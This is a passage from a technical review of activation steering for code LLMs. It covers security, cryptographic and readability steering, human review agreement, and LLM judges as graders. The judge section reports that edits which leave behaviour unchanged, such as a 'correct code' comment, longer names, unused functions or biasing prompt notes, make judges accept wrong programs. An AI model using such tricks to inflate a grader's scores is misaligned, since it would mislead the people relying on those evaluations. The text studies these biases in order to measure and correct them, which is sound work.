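This is more of a concern because the method steers only when a probe detects a risk, and a function that sorts a list or counts characters offers few chances to write a path traversal or an SQL injection. If the probes work as intended, the method should rarely steer the model on HumanEval. A good pass rate there would show that the method doesn't interfere when corrections aren't needed. Testing whether programs still work after a correction requires unit tests for the security tasks themselves. Yu and colleagues may well be right that the code still works, but these two figures can't establish it.

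### Cryptographic code: secure, valid and both

Lu and colleagues count security and function on the same output. Their method, CrypSteer, starts from the equal-length repair differences described earlier and finds the ten directions that account for most of their variation. It then picks one of these directions, and its sign, so that the average repair points that way for as many of the ten misuse types as possible. Each model gets one direction for four programming languages and all ten types.

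To test it, the researchers gave each model 200 prompts and generated 30 programs per prompt, or 6,000 programs in each condition. Every attempt stays in the denominator. A program is "secure" if it follows the policy for the targeted misuse, for example by using an approved hash function. It is "valid" if it parses or compiles, imports what it needs and contains the required cryptographic operations with suitable arguments and connections. "Secure-valid" requires both. The results without steering and then with it, in percent, were:

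| Model | Secure | Valid | Secure-valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1 → 77.1 | 72.7 → 69.5 | 47.5 → 57.2 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 46.3 → 56.7 | 37.9 → 39.3 | 21.3 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 → 67.0 | 74.7 → 72.0 | 44.8 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.2 → 69.5 | 73.8 → 72.2 | 50.6 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9 → 68.7 | 89.1 → 86.9 | 55.8 → 60.9 |

The joint rate rose for every model, but by less than the security rate. On Llama, the joint rate rose 9.7 points and the security rate rose 15.0, so about a third of the net increase in secure programs consisted of programs that weren't valid. That share was half on CodeGemma and slightly more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder.

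"Valid" is a weaker standard than passing unit tests. The checks confirm only that the program contains the right parts, correctly connected, so a valid program can still crash or return the wrong result. "Secure" covers only the targeted decision, so a program with a sound hash function and a hard-coded password can count as secure on a hashing task. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment would need broader security checks.

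In the same study, multiplying the secure and valid rates for unsteered Llama gives 45.1%, while the true joint rate is 47.5%. The product is 0.7 to 4.3 points too low for all five models, with and without steering. Secure programs were therefore valid more often than insecure ones, possibly because a program must contain a real cryptographic call to satisfy the policy. The opposite happens when a model writes only comments. The product was a fair approximation here, but the size and direction of its error could not be known without counting the joint rate.

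Much of the gain remains on kinds of code that weren't used to build the direction. For each combination of language and misuse type, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the direction without any examples from that language or that type. The joint rate still rose for every model, by 9.1 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with 9.7 and 2.3 when the direction was built from the full dataset. The layer and the scale of the intervention were still chosen using the full dataset, so the test wasn't completely independent.

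Lu and colleagues also built a direction by SCS-Code's method and applied it at the same layer and strength as their own. On Llama, CrypSteer had the higher security rate (77.1% versus 75.5%), but SCS-Code had the higher joint rate (58.5% versus 57.2%) because more of its programs were valid. On DeepSeek-Coder, the SCS-Code direction raised the security rate slightly, from 61.9% to 62.2%, but lowered the joint rate from 55.8% to 55.0%. Wendlinger's team had found their largest joint gain on a closely related DeepSeek model. The two studies used different prompts and training pairs, and the shared layer and strength may not suit SCS-Code, so its result on one benchmark does not reliably predict its result on another.

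## Readability, style and human review

A program can pass its tests and a scanner's checks and still be hard for another programmer to understand. Readability has no pass/fail test, so researchers use automatic scores or ask people to rate the code. Steering can improve most automatic scores without making the code clearer, and people often disagree about which code is clear.

### What the automatic scores count

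A linter checks source code against a list of style rules and common mistakes, such as unused variables or lines over a length limit. The number of warnings is the simplest automatic score.

Cyclomatic complexity measures how much a function branches. For an ordinary function, it is the number of decision points plus one, where each `if`, `for` or `while` is a decision point. One of the training pairs in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* closely resembles these two functions, which reverse the order of the words in a string:

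```python
def flip_words(text):
    return ' '.join(text.split()[::-1])

def flip_words(text):
    flipped = ''
    for word in text.split():
        flipped = word + ' ' + flipped
    return flipped.strip()
```

The first has no decision points and a complexity of 1, while the second has one loop and a complexity of 2. They do the same job, and a beginner might well find the second easier to follow, but the first gets the better score.

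Complexity can also fall because something useful is missing:

```python
def average(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return sum(items) / len(items)
```

Deleting the `if` and the line under it lowers the complexity from 2 to 1, and the function then crashes on an empty list.

Comment density is the share of lines that are comments. In another of the training pairs, the "high" version of the one-line function adds a comment saying that the code splits the string, reverses the words and joins them again. One line in three is now a comment, but the comment only repeats what the code does. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes an earlier study of Java projects in which the most common faults in comments were misleading the reader and restating the obvious. Both kinds of comment raise comment density. *Measuring how changes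 in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) points out that static analysis tools measure documentation as a proportion of the code and don't evaluate whether it makes the code easier to understand.

A composite score combines several such features, often with weights fitted to people's ratings. This should help in principle, but there is little evidence that it does for code written by models. The Stack Overflow paper cites a comparison in which composite scores disagreed with one another on AI-written code and correlated only weakly with developers' ratings. It also cites a finding that such scores missed readability improvements that developers had documented on GitHub.

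| Score | A change that improves it without making the code clearer |
|---|---|
| Number of lint warnings | Writing less code, or changing only the formatting |
| Lint warnings per line | Adding comment lines |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Leaving out input checks |
| Comment density | Adding comments that repeat the code |
| Line length | Breaking long lines in two |
| Name length | Lengthening names without making them more informative |
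| Composite score | Any of these, depending on the weights |

The task also affects the readability score. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that scores for human and model-written code largely overlapped. The models had a slight advantage, but it was weaker on LeetCode problems, where GPT-5 scored below the human baseline. Steered and unsteered programs therefore need to come from the same tasks.

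A worse code quality score can be hard to interpret. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that when AI agents edited code to make it more readable, traditional quality metrics often got worse. Either the agents failed or the metrics didn't capture the improvement, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

### Three vectors for readability

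In the multitask paper, Huifan Gao and colleagues steer simultaneously toward more comments, better names and lower cyclomatic complexity. They test DeepSeek-R1-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct and CodeLlama-13B-Instruct. For each of the three properties, they prepare a low and a high version of a solution to 300 MBPP problems. A one-line function for reversing words is the bad example for comments but the good example for naming and complexity, so a single "readability" vector might not be enough.

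To build each vector, Gao and colleagues start from the usual difference in activations for each pair and then center the differences:

centered difference = difference for one pair − average difference over all pairs

The average they subtract is the difference-of-means vector that most other studies steer with. The method then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the remaining differences vary most. This direction could still represent comment density if some pairs differ much more in their comments than others, or it could represent something else that varies between pairs, such as program length. The calculation also doesn't determine the direction's sign, so a further step has to establish which way is "more readable".

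The method also requires the three directions to be at right angles within each layer, to reduce interference between them. But on DeepSeek and CodeLlama, no layer receives more than one of the vectors, and directions from different layers can still overlap in the residual stream.

Gao and colleagues use two measures of success. The main one is the probability that the model answers favourably when asked about a given piece of code, for example whether its comment density is high or its naming is good. This probability rose with steering strength for all three models. However, a model that calls every program readable would get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues elsewhere call this measure accuracy, but accuracy would also require the model to recognise unreadable code. Separate scores for the readable and unreadable examples would show whether the model had become better at judging code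 or only more likely to answer favourably.

The second measure uses the probabilities the model assigns to the prepared solutions:

ratio = average negative log-likelihood of the readable version ÷ average negative log-likelihood of the unreadable version

A lower negative log-likelihood means the model assigns the text a higher probability, so a lower ratio indicates a stronger relative preference for the readable version. The change was statistically significant for all nine combinations of model and property (p < 0.0002 for each).

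But the ratio can fall even when the model finds both versions less probable. Suppose the values are 1.2 for the readable version and 1.0 for the unreadable one, a ratio of 1.2. A disturbance that adds 1.0 to both lowers the ratio to 2.2 ÷ 2.0, or 1.1, although the difference between them is unchanged. The same happens whenever the ratio starts above 1 and both values rise by the same amount. Comparing the intervention with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the change comes from this effect.

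In a pilot experiment on DeepSeek, Gao and colleagues found that the two measures improved together as steering got stronger. They take this as support for using the yes-or-no questions as a proxy for generation, but the support is weak because any two quantities that change steadily with steering strength will be correlated. Neither measure scores code that the steered model wrote itself.

They measured correctness with multiple-choice questions, in which the model had to identify the correct program among four. Correctness tended to decline as the vectors got stronger. They highlight these settings as good compromises:

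| Model | Strengths for comments, naming and complexity | Loss of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 1.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.5, 5.0, 3.0 | 0.95% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 5.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 0.28% |

These losses are small, but recognising a good program is easier than writing one, as with the choice between secure and insecure snippets. A score that starts near the 25% expected from guessing also has little room to fall.

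The paper claims a theoretical limit on the damage as well, but its theorem doesn't provide one. In simplified form, the theorem says:

probability of the correct answer with steering ≤ P₀ ÷ (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × m)

Here P₀ is the probability without steering, and m grows with steering strength. If P₀ is 0.6 and m is 1.5, the probability with steering is at most 0.5, so it could be 0.49 or 0.05. The theorem limits how well the steered model can do, but Gao and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how much worse the model can get.

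The measurements support the claim that the vectors change the model's answers about readability and its relative preference between prepared solutions. They don't show that the model writes more readable code or that this code still works. Both would be fairly easy to test, since a short script can count comments and decision points in generated programs, and MBPP comes with unit tests.

### A target that can be read off the text

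Steering toward a programming language is much easier to evaluate, because anyone can see whether a program is in Python or C++. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon tested this kind of steering on CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides Python and C++, they used four pairs of competing libraries, such as Matplotlib and Seaborn for plotting.

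With neutral prompts, the unsteered models nearly always chose the more common language or library. Steering shifted all three models toward the target, and on CodeGemma it often determined the choice almost completely. The effect was weaker on Llama and for rarer libraries. It often persisted even when the prompt asked for the opposite language or library.

Rahman, Guha and Menon also raised the strength from 1 to 4.5 while steering CodeGemma between Matplotlib and Seaborn. The share of outputs that matched the target kept rising, but beyond a moderate strength the outputs became increasingly repetitive or incomplete. A half-finished program can still be recognisable as Seaborn code. They also chose the layer for each vector by counting outputs that matched the target, without considering whether the code worked.

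Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Steering Conceptual Bias via Transformer Latent-Subspace Activation*, measured a similar effect from a single neuron. They let Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct choose between C++ and Python for 84 mostly scientific programming tasks, with 25 samples per task. Without steering, it chose C++ about 73% of the time. When they amplified one neuron associated with C++, it chose C++ in about 80% to 100% of samples on almost every task. The language label at the start of the code block is enough to determine this result.

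Sharma and Raman print one of the steered programs, which is meant to solve a system of equations by Gauss-Seidel iteration. It counts as a success because it is clearly C++, but it won't compile as printed because it uses the variable `sum` outside the block that declares it. Even with that fixed, the function never returns the solution. The example shows that a working program and a broken one would get the same language score. Steering didn't necessarily make the answer worse, because the unsteered Python program is also wrong. Its main loop ignores the right-hand side of the equations. They say that they did not fully validate the code's correctness.

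The paper also describes a more elaborate method with a probe in every layer. Its main result is that the probes' average accuracy in picking the right steering direction rose from 40.5% to 55.6% on the same model. The paper presents this as reliable control over the generated language, but probe accuracy doesn't measure which language the model writes in.

A steering vector can control very well which programming language a model writes in and still have no useful effect on the quality of its code. The language may be settled by the first few tokens, since the rest of the program then has to follow the same syntax, but readability depends on many choices throughout the program and on who is reading.

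### How well reviewers agree

Human review can detect problems that tests miss. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 patches written by AI agents, using models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software repositories. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were for poor code quality and others for bugs that the tests had missed.

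To estimate the noise in human review, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. Adjusting for this baseline reduces the gap between the AI patches' test pass rate and their approval rate from 35 percentage points to 24. The baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way because it comes from only 47 patches. Only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the 68% measures disagreement between reviewers only indirectly.

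Other studies had several people review the same code. In *DRAINCODE* (2026), three experienced Python programmers rated 240 outputs without knowing which of four generation methods had produced them. They scored naming, comments, formatting, complexity and adherence to standards from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for readability was 0.78. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the programs, so 1 means perfect agreement.

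Agreement was much lower in *ICAE-Bench* (2026), where three graduate annotators rated the design quality of 200 model-written repositories from 0 to 100. The ICC was 0.221 if differences in strictness count as disagreement and 0.367 if they don't. The second figure matters more for steering, because a reviewer who rates both versions of a program should be about equally strict with each.

Averaging over several reviewers makes the ratings more reliable. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability:

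k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.367, three reviewers give 0.63, and it takes seven to reach 0.8.

The automatic critic in ICAE-Bench correlated with the average human rating of design quality at 0.471 and was off by about 18 points on average. Noise in the human ratings explains some of this, but a perfect critic could still reach a correlation of about 0.80, so this critic also misses much of what the annotators agree on.

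Even careful reviewers can have low agreement. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers to questions about code. Their agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.837 on correctness but only 0.324 on clarity. Alpha is also low when the rated items differ little, so the answers may have been about equally clear.

The choice of reviewers seems to matter too. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers with varying experience rated Java code written by a language model, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.14). It was hardly higher among developers with the same level of experience. A follow-up, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), recruited Java developers with similar backgrounds and found agreement of 0.78 on readability. The two studies seem to use different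 statistics, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Ratings from a similar group also show only what that group finds readable, which may be enough if the code is for one team.

### What a blind review would need

A search found no code-steering experiments that used the judgments of blind outside reviewers as their main outcome. When people in this field read the code, they mostly do it to check a scanner or an LLM judge. A proper review wouldn't be very complicated, though, and the studies above suggest how to run one.

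Reviewers should see the steered and unsteered programs for the same task in random order, without knowing which is which. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports that what reviewers know about an author can affect their judgement. In a steering experiment, reviewers may favour the version they believe the researchers improved. They may still recognise the steered programs without labels if those programs are full of comments, so the researchers should also ask reviewers to guess which version was steered and report how often they were right.

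At least two people need to rate each program, and preferably more where agreement is low. Showing reviewers some programs twice would measure how consistent each reviewer is, which matters because *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) found notable inconsistencies in developers' readability ratings. The researchers should publish an agreement figure for each property, since reviewers can agree on correctness but not on clarity, and an overall figure would not show the difference. They should also keep programs that reviewers disagree about. The 2024 study of Java code dropped snippets without a clear majority, which was reasonable for testing automatic scores against human labels, but doing so in a steering experiment would remove the cases where the effect is most doubtful.

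The researchers need to settle on the rubric before anyone sees the results. A single question about overall readability lets each reviewer decide what matters, while separate items like those in DRAINCODE show what changed. If only the comments score rises, the researchers should claim an improvement only in comments. Running both versions of the code through the same formatter before review would keep spacing and line breaks from influencing the ratings.

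Useless comments may still raise readability ratings. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter* (2025) cites evidence that comments can make code seem more readable whatever their quality. It would therefore help to also have reviewers predict the code's output or add a small feature, and to record their time and errors. Each reviewer should work with only one version of a given program, because they would already know the task when they saw a second version.

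Finally, researchers have to decide what to do with programs that fail their tests. If they show reviewers only the working programs from each condition, steering can appear to improve readability because the long, complicated programs it broke are left out. Comparing only tasks where both versions work avoids this, as long as the researchers also report how many tasks they excluded and which version failed.

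## LLM judges

Reviewing every program by hand is slow, and many tasks have no unit tests, so researchers often have another language model grade the code. Like scanners, these judges make mistakes, and if steering changes how often they do, the code can appear to improve when it hasn't.

### How a verdict becomes a score

The correctness figures for DuoSteer come from GPT-4.1. For each program, Yan and Yao send it one prompt with the task, the code and a list of common faults. GPT-4.1 has to compare the code with the task and return the faults it finds, each with a severity, in a fixed format that a script can read. The severities determine the score:

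| Fault | Severity | Program counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dependency declarations | Negligible | Correct |
| No error message for unexpected input | Negligible | Correct |
| Inefficient or unnecessary statements | Negligible | Correct |
| Edge case not handled | Small | Incorrect |
| Logic error | Major | Incorrect |
| Undefined function or variable | Fatal | Incorrect |
| Unfinished code | Fatal | Incorrect |

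A program scores 1 if GPT-4.1 reports no faults or only negligible ones. Otherwise it scores 0, presumably even when GPT-4.1's answer is in the wrong format. The correctness rate C is the average of these scores.

These rules alone will make the judge disagree with unit tests on some programs. A program with a missing import crashes when a test runs it, but the judge can treat the import as a missing dependency and accept the program. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass a few tests, but the judge should reject the program if it detects the bug.

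In the prompt, Yan and Yao also tell GPT-4.1 to ignore security issues, including calls to `eval` and `pickle`, disabled certificate checks and missing input validation "for security purposes". They want V and C to measure separate failures. Without this instruction, replacing a dangerous call could improve both numbers even if the program worked no better than before.

This depends on GPT-4.1 following the instruction. If it still rejects some working programs because they call `eval`, steering the model away from `eval` will raise C without fixing anything. The boundary is also sometimes unclear, since a missing input check can be both a security flaw and a failure to do what the task asked.

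The template comes from Tong and Zhang's *CodeJudge* (2024), which lists eight types of fault that its authors often found in generated code and sorts them into four levels of severity. Yan and Yao say they use the template verbatim, but their prompt lists seven types, and they seem to have added the passage about security.

### Agreement with a human label

One of the two reasons Yan and Yao give for trusting the judge is the template's published accuracy, which was 80.6% on HumanEval-X and 74.6% on BigCodeBench, two coding benchmarks. The judge in those tests was GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model than GPT-4.1. Tong and Zhang found that their method beat an earlier one based on GPT-3.5 even when the judge was the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct. So the template seems to help, but we can't infer from these results how accurate GPT-4.1 is with a modified prompt on security-related tasks.

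The other reason is more relevant. One of the paper's authors labelled 500 outputs by hand, 100 for each weakness, and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict on 467 of them, or 93.4%. Yan and Yao also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave "correct" verdicts at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported kappa of about 0.87 implies chance agreement of about 50%, so roughly half of the sampled programs must have been correct. If both graders had called 90% of the programs correct, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 467 matches would have given a kappa of only 0.63.

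This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 and the author usually agree, but weaker evidence about the effect of steering, because Yan and Yao don't say how many of the 500 outputs came from steered models or how many of the 33 disagreements occurred in each condition. They also don't say whether the author knew the condition or had seen GPT-4.1's verdict. Four of the five weaknesses have only 51 test questions, so a sample of 100 outputs for each must mix several conditions or include programs from outside the test.

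Suppose that half of the 500 programs were steered and that all 33 disagreements were faulty steered programs that GPT-4.1 accepted. The judge would then overstate the steered model's correctness by 13 points, which is more than DuoSteer's average gain of 7.5 points in C. The real errors are very unlikely to be this lopsided, but an overall agreement of 93.4% doesn't rule out a smaller imbalance.

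### The judge and the unit tests on the same programs

For three weaknesses, Yan and Yao also ran the benchmark's unit tests on the programs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The table shows the share of Llama's programs that GPT-4.1 and the unit tests each counted as correct, without steering and with DuoSteer. The last two columns give the change in the number of programs counted as correct, out of 51.

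| Weakness | GPT-4.1 judge | Unit tests | Change (judge) | Change (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | 90.2% → 82.3% | 86.3% → 78.4% | −4 | −4 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | 25.5% → 27.5% | 43.1% → 51.0% | +1 | +4 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 58.8% → 94.1% | 62.7% → 88.2% | +18 | +13 |

The judge and the tests show the same direction for each of the three changes, as Yan and Yao emphasise, but they give different numbers of correct programs and different sizes for both gains. For deserialization, the judge's gain is more than a third larger than the tests' gain. For code injection, the judge's gain is a quarter of the tests' gain. Totals across the three weaknesses hide most of these differences, because they are close, with a gain of 15 correct programs on the judge and 13 on the tests.

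The gap between the test results and GPT-4.1's verdicts is widest for code injection. Without steering, 22 programs passed their tests and GPT-4.1 accepted 13, so it rejected at least nine that passed. With steering, it rejected at least 12 of the 26 that passed. It may have penalised them for calling `eval` despite the instruction. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap grew even though CodeQL flagged seven fewer programs after steering.

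The tests may also be wrong. Yan and Yao point out that each task has only a few tests, and that these require an exact match with the expected output, so they can fail a program that gives the right answer in a slightly different form. To find out whether the tests or the judge is right, someone would have to read the programs on which they disagree.

The results for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct suggest that discounting the judge's gains by a fixed amount wouldn't correct its errors. For deserialization, the judge's score, C, rose from 45.1% to 49.0% (the second figure is calculated from the published joint score), while the share passing the tests rose from 38.0% to 56.9%. With the same prompt and type of weakness, the judge overstated the gain on Llama relative to the tests and greatly understated it on Qwen.

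The comparison does support two of the earlier conclusions about Llama's joint rate. When unit-test totals replace the judge's, the minimum gains are still 15 programs for cross-site scripting and 27 for deserialization, so these two improvements don't depend on GPT-4.1's judgments.

The entire gain for faulty certificate checks comes from ten additional programs that GPT-4.1 accepted after steering. The benchmark has no tests for that weakness, and CodeQL flagged one more program after steering than before. The benchmark also has no tests for path traversal.

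GPT-4.1, the judge, probably influenced the steering as well as the score. Yan and Yao define correctness by GPT-4.1's verdict, so it presumably also labelled the pairs used to build the correctness vector. Its verdicts helped determine which settings they reported, through C(1 − V). Both steps could favour programs that GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts, much as labelling with CodeQL can favour weaknesses that CodeQL misses.

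### Edits that leave the program's behaviour unchanged

Steering can change a judge's error rate only if the judge reacts to something other than correctness. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges do this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using programs that people had submitted to AtCoder's beginner contests. For each of five programming languages, they took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems and removed the comments. They then made six kinds of edit that don't affect what a program does, and asked six judge models whether each version was correct.

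The table gives the results for GPT-4o on Python code:

| Edit | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment that says "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
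| One function that is never called | 77.7% | 32.8% |

The claim of expertise had little effect, but a two-word comment that the code was correct led GPT-4o to accept about half of the wrong programs. In a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, this comment would raise the share accepted from 60.8% to 70.6%, so a steering experiment scored this way would appear to gain almost ten points.

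The judge's overall accuracy barely shows the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 71.6%, because it accepted more of the correct programs too. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, accuracy on the Python programs rose from 66.3% to 70.7%, while the share of programs it accepted nearly doubled, from 32.8% to 62.6%. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might conclude the comment had improved the judge.

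Moon and colleagues looked more closely at names and length with Gemini-2.0-Flash, again on Python. Random one-letter names made this judge slightly stricter. From two letters upwards it became more lenient, and the effect grew with the length of the names. Adding functions that the program never calls had a similar effect:

| Unused functions added | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
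|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 81.6% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Adding eight unused functions made the programs more than five times as long. Adding just one had no consistent effect across the six judges, though it made GPT-4o stricter on Python.

A steering vector may well change a program's comments, names or length, though it is unlikely to make the model write "correct code" above every function. Steering for readability is meant to change comments and names. If a judge is more lenient toward commented code with long names, a readability vector could raise the correctness score without fixing any bugs.

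However, the exact figures shouldn't be applied to DuoSteer. The six judges didn't include GPT-4.1 and are all fairly old now, and meaningful long names may affect a judge differently from random letters. Larger models weren't reliably more robust in this experiment, so a newer judge still needs to be tested.

### Descriptions that favour one program

Some judges compare two programs and pick the better one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) studied this design with 5,352 pairs of answers, each with one good and one bad answer. The pairs cover writing code, repairing code and predicting the expected output for a test. They left the answers unchanged and added a short note to the judge's prompt, such as a statement that the first answer was a refined version of the second. They tested twelve kinds of bias, including bias from the order of the two answers.

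These are the results for one judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on the code-writing pairs:

| What the prompt says about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| It has a confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| It is a refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| It is an extended, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% |

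Without any note, this judge picked the first program 58% of the time. When a note in the prompt described the first program's tone as confident, the judge picked that program 92% of the time. With the note, its average accuracy over the two orders was 50.5%, about chance. If Zhao and colleagues had tested only the pairs with the correct program first, the note would have seemed to raise accuracy from 61% to 93%.

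To save money, they tested a GPT model only with the correct answer first. Calling that answer refined raised accuracy on code-writing pairs from 80.0% to 89.2%, but the gain could reflect either better judgement or a stronger preference for the first answer. The losses are easier to interpret. On the test-prediction pairs, a note that the correct answer came with rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%, so irrelevant information can distract a fairly strong judge too.

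Zhao and colleagues also ran each comparison twice to measure how often a judge repeated its verdict. The note about a confident tone raised this rate from 58.6% to 86.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. But high consistency can simply mean that the judge has a strong bias. A judge that ignored the code and picked the first program at random 92% of the time would repeat its verdict in 85% of cases.

A third judge, Qwen3-4B, produced a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and its accuracy figures leave out the rest. In a steering experiment, missing verdicts could create a difference between conditions if the judge failed more often on strange or broken programs. Researchers should report the number of missing verdicts separately for steered and unsteered code, and say how they counted them.

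### Which remedies helped

As one remedy, Moon and colleagues had the judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash, write test cases before giving a verdict on Python programs. This helped most against misleading comments, which lowered the share of correct programs accepted by 10.8 points under the original prompt and 3.3 points under the new one. It helped much less against the "correct code" comment. In a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs, that comment raised the share accepted by about ten points under the original prompt and about seven under the new one. The judge's accuracy on unedited programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.75%.

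Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the two answers, using neutral prompts, repeating each comparison, and using tests or human reviewers when the verdicts conflict. They didn't measure how well these remedies work. Swapping the order should cancel a preference for the first position, because each program then appears first equally often. It can't remove a bias caused by the steered program's comments or names, because those stay with the program in either position.

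DuoSteer gives its judge one program at a time, so there is no order to swap. Stripping comments and running a formatter before judging would remove some style differences, but longer names and extra functions would remain. None of these measures shows whether the judge still treats the two conditions equally.

### How judge errors affect the measured gain

The formula for a scanner's vulnerability rate also works for a judge, with "correct" in place of "vulnerable":

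J = c × s + (1 − c) × f

Here J is the share of programs that the judge accepts and c is the share that are correct. The judge accepts a share s of the correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones.

Suppose an LLM judge accepts a share s of correct programs and a share f of wrong ones. If steering changes neither share, the judge shrinks a real gain but, apart from random variation, can't create one. For example, if s is 95% and f is 10%, a true rise in correctness of 20 percentage points appears as a rise of (0.95 − 0.10) × 20 = 17 points.

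The result is different if the judge becomes more lenient toward wrong programs. Suppose steering leaves the true share of correct programs at 60%, but changes the style of the code so that the judge accepts 25% of the wrong programs instead of 10%. For 1,000 programs in each condition, the counts are:

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 600 | 600 |
| Correct programs accepted | 570 | 570 |
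| Wrong programs | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's score | 61% | 67% |

The LLM judge's score rises by six points, although the steered model solves no more tasks than before. Judging more programs would measure this difference more precisely, but the difference still would not reflect better code.

When correctness and both error rates change, the total change in the score has three parts:

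change in J = (s − f) × change in c + c′ × change in s + (1 − c′) × change in f

Here s and f are the rates without steering, and c′ is the true share of correct programs with steering. Only the first part reflects a change in code quality. The last part is largest when most programs are wrong, because the judge can then accept more of them by mistake. If only 30% of the programs were correct in the example above, the same change in f would raise the score by 10.5 points instead of 6. Judges therefore need the most checking on hard tasks, where small models fail most often.

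Researchers could easily miss this with a single check on a mixture of steered and unsteered programs. With equal numbers from the two conditions, the judge in the example would agree with the truth on 90% of the programs and have a kappa of 0.79. Both figures look respectable, but no one could tell from them that agreement was 93% without steering and 87% with it.

### Checking the judge in each condition

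Researchers need to measure s and f separately for steered and unsteered programs. They can mix random samples from both conditions and have someone label them without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that people make their first assessment before seeing the judge's preference, so that it doesn't influence them. Removing code comments would make it harder to guess which programs were steered. Where good tests exist, running them can replace some of the reading.

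With these labels, it is possible to estimate the true share of correct programs in each condition:

c = (J − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the worked example, this gives (0.61 − 0.10) ÷ 0.85 = 0.60 without steering and (0.67 − 0.25) ÷ 0.70 = 0.60 with it, so the false gain disappears. But the correction has to use separate error rates for each condition. If a researcher combined the two samples, s would be 0.95 and f would be 0.175, and the estimates would be 56.1% and 63.9%, increasing the false gain from six points to nearly eight.

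The samples need enough wrong programs to estimate f, because correct programs provide no information about it. If 40 of 100 labelled programs are wrong, a judge that accepts 10% of wrong programs would accept four, and one that accepts 25% would accept ten. These counts are small, so the estimates need confidence intervals.

The labeled set needs to include a sample of tasks on which the judge's verdict stayed the same, as well as tasks on which it changed. Labeling only the changed verdicts is a quick way to find out whether the apparent fixes are real, but it misses programs that steering broke or repaired without changing the verdict.

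A researcher could also check the judge without labels by editing the unsteered programs to resemble the steered ones, for example with similar comments and names, without changing their behaviour. Any change in the judge's score would be an error. This only detects biases triggered by features the researcher thought to imitate, but it is easy enough to run on every program.

For DuoSteer, blind labelling would be most useful where there are no unit tests. Llama wrote 51 programs on certificate checks and 70 on path traversal in each of the two conditions, or 242 in total. One of the paper's authors has already labelled more than twice that many.

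## Sample size and the choice of steering strength

If an experiment has too few tasks, a handful of programs that turn out well by chance can look like an effect of steering, even when the scanner or judge is perfect. The risk grows when researchers try many steering strengths and report the one that scored best on the test questions.

### Fifty-one questions per weakness

In the DuoSteer test by Yan and Yao, every weakness except path traversal has only 51 questions, so one program changes the rate by about 2 percentage points. For a rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the data) extends about 14 points either way.

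The table gives the change in DuoSteer's joint score, C(1 − V), in points. The 95% interval is in brackets, followed by the p-value.

| Weakness | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
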